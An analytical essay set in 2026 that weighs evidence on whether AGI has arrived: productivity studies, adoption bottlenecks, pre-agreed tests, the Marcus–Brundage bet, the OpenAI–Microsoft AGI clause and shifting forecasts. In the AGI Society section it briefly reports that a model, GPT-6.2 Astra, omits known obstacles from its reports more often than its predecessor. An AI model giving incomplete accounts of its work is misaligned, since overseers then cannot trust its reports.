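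Anthropic (2026) studied how people used Claude in November 2025. The company had earlier estimated that broad adoption could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, it lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for tasks at which Claude failed, and lowered it further after allowing for parts of jobs that AI can't speed up. One point a year adds up to about 10% over a decade, more than ten times Acemoglu's limit for GDP. The difference between labour productivity and GDP can't explain so large a gap. Anthropic sells AI, and its figure assumes broad adoption.

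The 2026 studies suggest that Acemoglu's assumed saving was too low for some kinds of work. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), 2,234 people made advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The pairs with AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker, with better text but worse images. Few people work on an advertisement before it is finished, so there are fewer stages at which a gain can be lost.

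It is harder to say whether productivity gains across the whole economy have already exceeded Acemoglu's estimate. If software development makes up 2% of the economy, and the 30% rise in releases represents 30% more value from the same labour and capital, software alone would add 0.6% to productivity, nearly all the gain Acemoglu estimated for a decade. If the use of new apps is the better measure, those apps have so far added close to zero. The studies of developers can't show which measure is right, and a rise in national productivity could have causes other than AI.

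Employment data have a similar problem. A firm whose staff each produce 46% more needs fewer people only if it wants less than 46% more output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level and pull requests per developer to 2.09 times, which implies that about 50% more people were contributing code. Some were probably managers, whose output rose by the largest percentage when they adopted AI. One growing company is weak evidence about the national labour market, but it shows that employment can hold steady or rise even when AI has a large effect. Employment could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, for example if firms cut staff to pay for data centres.

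### Decades or months

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Early factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings, skills and managers. In their study of repositories, He and colleagues cite research that found investment in computers between the 1970s and the 1990s also paid off only where firms reorganised. The difference they found between old and new repositories resembles the one between old and new factories.

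People who expect faster change reply that an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, whereas a capable AI agent might rewrite old software, organize a firm's records and train its staff. Some obstacles are already shrinking in this way. Astra can operate programs through the screen when nobody has written a connector, and R&D World describes how a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, now lets one agent work across a laboratory's notebook software and email. At the company with the doubling target, AI created a backlog of code to review and within months took over much of the reviewing.

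Eastwood quotes Demirer as expecting AI to resolve bottlenecks that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge, but many bottlenecks do depend on such knowledge. An agent can draft a regulatory filing, but drug companies insist that a person review it before it goes to an agency, and a faster or more accurate draft doesn't remove that rule. An agent also can't be sued or lose a professional license, so somebody has to decide who pays for its mistakes, and insurers and courts often want years of records first. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) adds that scientific datasets have to be ready for agents to use and that peer review needs help to cope with more papers. Agents could do much of the work of preparing datasets, but improving peer review also depends on whom scientists trust.

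The evidence from software suggests that adoption in that industry won't take decades, since one company reached its target in ten months. It had unlimited tools, modern code and a boss who wanted the change. A hospital with thirty-year-old records and a strict regulator has none of these advantages, so the electricity comparison seems a better guide there. New firms could speed up adoption by starting without the old systems, but only in industries they are able to enter.

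### Telling slow adoption from weak capability

Low use of AI fits both explanations, so statistics on how many firms have adopted it can't separate them. Changes in one thing at a time are more informative:

| What happens | If capability is the limit | If adoption is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A firm installs a better model and changes nothing else | Output soon rises | Output hardly changes |
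| A firm gives the same model more data and authority | Output hardly changes | Output rises |
| Experts examine work that is waiting for approval | They find many serious errors | They find few |
| New firms build their work around agents | They do little better than old firms | They do much better |

The first comparison is difficult to make. He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of three new models at a company whose use of AI was rising steeply at the same time. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, they found an effect as large as those for the real dates. They also had no record of which model each developer was using. A firm could avoid both problems by randomly choosing which teams receive the newer model and, separately, which receive wider access. If only the teams with both improved, each constraint would have prevented any gain from removing the other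 alone.

Reviewers' behaviour is also ambiguous. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that scientists followed up on AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. Some follow-ups will have corrected mistakes, and others will have refined a good answer. Approvals without comment at the software company could mean that the code was sound or that tired reviewers had stopped reading it. Researchers could find out by planting known errors in a sample of the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch nearly all of them and find hardly any other errors, the continuing requirement for review is an obstacle to adoption.

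Andon Market is an informal version of the second comparison. Luna had plenty of authority but failed to remember its own attendance policy, and more authority would not have fixed that.

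## Tests set in advance and the opinions of experts

Agreeing on a test before seeing the result makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever a model just did was what mattered all along. This protects against reading too much into either a success, such as proving a theorem, or a failure, such as mismanaging a shop.

Setting tests in advance guards against two mistakes. Sceptics make the first when they raise the bar after each success. Musser recalls that as programs mastered chess, Go and conversation, the field kept redrawing the boundary between machines and people to keep the two apart. Anyone who always does this can never be proved wrong. Enthusiasts make the second mistake when they announce AGI based on whichever test a system happened to pass. Suppose researchers have proposed 20 tests, and a narrow system has a 10% chance of passing each one through luck or special training.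 If those chances are independent, the system will pass at least one test with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If everyone agrees on one test beforehand, the chance of a false alarm is only 10%.

Daniel Litt, the mathematician who in January had put the models at the level of a contest problem, had already committed to a test. In March 2025 he started a social media thread mocking inflated predictions about AI, which led to a wager over whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. By August 2026 he had conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Without the wager, he could have said afterwards that journal papers were the wrong test.

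Raising the bar is sometimes right, though. Many people once thought that playing chess well took general intelligence, but Deep Blue's victory showed that chess was a poor test of it. The fair thing then is to admit that the old test was bad and name a replacement before the next system comes out. Companies can train for a test set in advance, so it works best if its rules are public and its questions are private.

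### Jobs, coffee and a degree

Three of the older proposals test machines on things people do in ordinary life. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, suggested an employment test in 2005. A machine passes if it can do the jobs people are paid to do. Until then, the share of those jobs it can do acceptably measures its progress. This is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter but has the advantage of producing a number.

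The number depends heavily on whether one counts jobs or tasks. If AI could do 90% of the tasks in every job but not the rest, its score would be zero if one counted whole jobs. Astra's results on Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench are shares of sampled tasks, so neither is a score on Nilsson's test.

In Wozniak's coffee test, a robot must enter a house it has never seen, find the coffee, the machine, a mug and some water, and make a cup. The closest evidence comes from Figure's home trial and π0.7's use of unfamiliar kitchen appliances. It suggests that a robot might sometimes pass, but not that one could pass in most houses.

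Ben Goertzel proposed the robot student test, in which a machine enrols at a university, takes the same classes as human students and earns a degree. Current models could probably pass many of the written exams. But a degree takes years, and later courses require students to remember earlier ones, so the test also measures lasting learning, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

### The AGI Society's comparison

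Four days after Huang's announcement, the AGI Society checked Astra's published results against these and other proposals. It said first that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The available results were strong. Besides the scores on office work and ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI had reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and, with tools allowed, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

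However, many of the proposed tests had no direct result for Astra. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. A system passes the Lovelace Test if it originates something that its designers can't explain. Language models may now pass this test too easily and for the wrong reason, since their builders can't fully explain most of what the models write, including the mistakes.

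Using results from earlier models is a reasonable stopgap because newer models are usually better, though that isn't a safe assumption for every ability. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra leaves known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The missing results in the comparison mean only that the claim about Astra went further than the tests did, not that Astra failed them.

The AGI Society's warning against adding up the feats of separate systems applies even to systems from the same company. OpenAI's stronger internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra formalised and verified it, so neither system should be credited with both achievements.

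Engineers can join several systems together and fairly call the result one system if it works without a person deciding which part to use. To do that, it must identify the kind of problem, pass it to the right component, detect when that component is wrong, and respond sensibly when no suitable component exists. Those abilities are a large part of what people mean by generality, and a list of separate achievements provides no evidence of them.

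### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The most detailed test set in advance is a bet that Marcus made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the ten tasks they agreed on. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Both accept that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

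They left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on robotics. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but engineers may adapt a system to each task for something like $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges will decide, with broad discretion. It has not yet had to rule, so any status in December 2026 is a judgment from indirect evidence:

1. *Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything.* Unsettled. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 put four shuffled frames of a short video in the right order 91% of the time. A two-hour film has about 170,000 frames, and getting a joke takes more than knowing what happened first.
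2. *Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.* Likely, but unproven. GPT-5 already had full marks for reading and writing in the AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues, though those tests don't show how reliably a model can interpret a whole unfamiliar novel.
3. *Write biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without obvious hallucinations.* Unsettled. In February, the International AI Safety Report recorded broad agreement that AI could not very reliably produce text free of false statements. The bet rules out only obvious inventions, which is a lower standard.
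4. *Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.* Met for one kind of game. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. Those games wait for the player to move, and many commercial games don't. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, but that was before Astra.
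5. *Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.* Unsettled. The doubts in the International AI Safety Report apply here too, although a program can look up every case in a brief to see whether it exists, and the rules leave room for such an addition.
6. *Reliably build bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language.* Partly met. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 models would complete half of some software tasks that take a person years. The tasks in question are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the forecast falls to hours or days, and the bet specifies "reliably".
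7. *Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement.* Not met. In late November, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* judged AI to be still "remarkably bad" at writing. He is one reader, but he uses these models constantly and is enthusiastic about much of what they do.
8. *Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.* Doubtful. Mowshowitz's complaint is about writing in general, and a screenplay could be easier or harder than a book. The judges will have to imagine the finished film.
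9. *Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.* Arguably met in mathematics. Mowshowitz's *AI #189* counts solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in OpenAI's October release, and most of that release came from single prompts. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a greater achievement but had months of guidance from Alpöge. Outside mathematics, the evidence is thinner. Mowshowitz's *AI #191* reports that 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, which suggests that they didn't think it had made one yet.
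10. *Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify.* Close. Besides Astra's work on Navier–Stokes, Anthropic has used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports. The agreed standard is 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas, and a system that succeeded on 95% of papers would have only a 36% chance of that.

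The strongest cases are therefore tasks 4, 9 and 10, though all three are open to dispute. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI will have to succeed at all eight of the others, including those that require reliability.

At the agreed stakes, Brundage needed a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000/22,000). But when the bet was new, 54 people on the public forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). They were much more optimistic about single tasks over a longer period, giving AI a 99% chance of understanding a novel before 2030 and a 90% chance of formalising proofs.

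Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and accuses Marcus of shifting to them after helping to develop the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published. The first point is right. Hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-calibre book, and nobody has also won an Oscar for a screenplay and a Nobel Prize in science, so the bet would exclude every person alive. But Marcus and Brundage chose the tasks 20 months before Astra existed, so the list has not changed. They also said only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. A system that managed five could still be general, so the bet cannot prove that AGI has not arrived.

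### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft had far more money at stake than Marcus and Brundage did. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies tried to write AGI into their partnership. When the partnership began in 2019, OpenAI intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the resulting clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so someone had to be able to determine when it had.

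The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to serve as a test. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, described a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Accountants can measure profit, but it is a poor stand-in for generality. A narrow system that designed one successful drug might earn $100 billion, while a fully general one might earn little if competitors gave theirs away. The agreement also required only the *ability* to generate the profits, which someone would have had to estimate.

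It was also unclear whether the right party was deciding if AGI had been reached. Previously, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely (Fortune, 2025). In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. The declaration also became less important, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel confirmed AGI, the revenue-sharing agreement would still end, and Microsoft could lose access to confidential research methods before 2030.

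Six months later, the payment terms stopped depending on AGI too. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI will keep sharing revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison interpreted this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

The companies tried relying on one party's judgment, a sum of money and a panel before settling on calendar dates. They may have had other reasons for the change, since the same deal let OpenAI sell through any cloud provider. Still, two firms with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake found it easier to drop the term than to keep relying on it. The timing also affects how much weight Brockman's September statement deserves. Before October 2025, a formal declaration of AGI could have ended Microsoft's rights, so both companies would have had to treat it as a serious legal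 matter. By September 2026, OpenAI's president could welcome everyone to the AGI era without changing what either company owed the other.

### The AAAI survey

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, published the most widely quoted survey on the subject as part of a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

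The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, roughly a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% probably comes from well under 475 people. If between 31% and 55% answered the AGI questions, the sample was about 150 to 260 people, with a margin of error of five to seven percentage points. Letting respondents choose their themes matters more than the margin of error, because people with strong views on AGI were presumably the most likely to answer questions about it.

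The wording also limits what the result shows. Someone could consistently think that scaling current approaches will fail and that AGI will arrive in three years by another route. It is also unclear whether later events have proved the 76% wrong, because nobody defined "current approaches". Astra is still a large neural network trained on text, but much of its ability comes from reinforcement learning, and it got its best scores on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning. A respondent could count all of that as scaling, or as the new ideas they had said were necessary.

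In a newer survey, from 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) questioned 350 experts. Almost 70% believed that the leading AI companies would be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. This shows that experts expect the technology to matter a great deal, but it can't update the 76% figure, because a company can become very powerful with systems that are not AGI.

### Why forecasts shortened in 2026

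Forecasters pushed back their expected dates for AGI in 2025, then brought them forward again. The Metaculus forecast moved from July 2031 in early 2025 to November 2033 about a year later, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that follows AI closely. Reasoning models had become much better at mathematics and code, but not much better at tasks such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of their improvement appeared to come from thinking for longer, which is too expensive to keep increasing at the same rate.

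Opinions then changed within weeks. Wiblin cites the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who dismissed AI agents as slop in October 2025 and thought they needed another decade. By December he was comparing them to a powerful alien tool. Forecasts shortened partly because agents could finish whole projects. Other reasons were METR's time horizons, AI's first important results in mathematics, and Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, which made it more plausible that AI would speed up its own development. In October 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #190* reported that forecasts for self-improving AI were still shortening and had moved into 2027.

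Revenue was another reason, and it shows how risky it is to extend a short trend. By Wiblin's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and growing at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. At that pace it would have reached about $143 billion by mid-August and matched world output in early 2028. Mowshowitz gives the company's actual third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. That is extraordinary growth for a company of its size, but after only three months it was less than half of what the trend implied.

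In February, François Chollet expected models to saturate his benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in about a year, and said scores would rise quickly if the big companies targeted it. Astra reached 99.9% in September, seven months later. In the standard harness, the best score by November was 81.2%, so by that stricter measure his forecast could still turn out about right. His forecast was about a benchmark, so saturating it sooner than he expected doesn't commit him to an earlier date for AGI.

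High-profile predictions about AI have a poor record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of them and had settled five by August. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four failed because they put progress too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five forecasts are a very small sample, and a site that selects the most high-profile ones will collect the boldest. Litt and Chollet put progress too late, at least on mathematics and games.

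### Interests, reputations and what opinion can add

Executives who predict AGI usually gain if people believe them. An article in Fortune (2025) points out that such predictions help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing and energy. In the post announcing AGI, Huang also promised 400,000 more of his company's processors, The Next Web reported. But people don't always say what serves their financial interest. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, although he works for the company whose model Huang was praising. A statement against the speaker's interest is better evidence of what the speaker thinks.

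Critics have reputations to protect. Marcus has argued for more than two decades that systems like these have deep flaws, and he said in a keynote reported by R&D World that a paper he wrote in 2022 had got him "excommunicated" from the field. He also correctly predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint people. That history would make it hard for him to announce that AGI had arrived, while Huang has the opposite incentive. Marcus's bet with Brundage partly corrects for this, because he has written down what would count against him.

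When people without an obvious stake in Astra disagree, it is often about how to define AGI, so they could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

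Expert opinion is more useful where no program can score the result. It took a specialist like Moshkovitz to recognise that a proof contained a new kind of code, and it will take experienced editors to judge an obituary. Opinion is also the only evidence available about the future, and researchers can test it. They could ask experts for the probability that a named model will do a specified task by a given date, and score each answer by its squared error. A forecaster who gives Marcus an 83% chance of winning will have an error of 0.03 if he wins and 0.69 if he loses. Researchers would learn little about anyone's judgment from one question, but after a few dozen they could tell which experts, whether executives, critics or neither, had been worth listening to.
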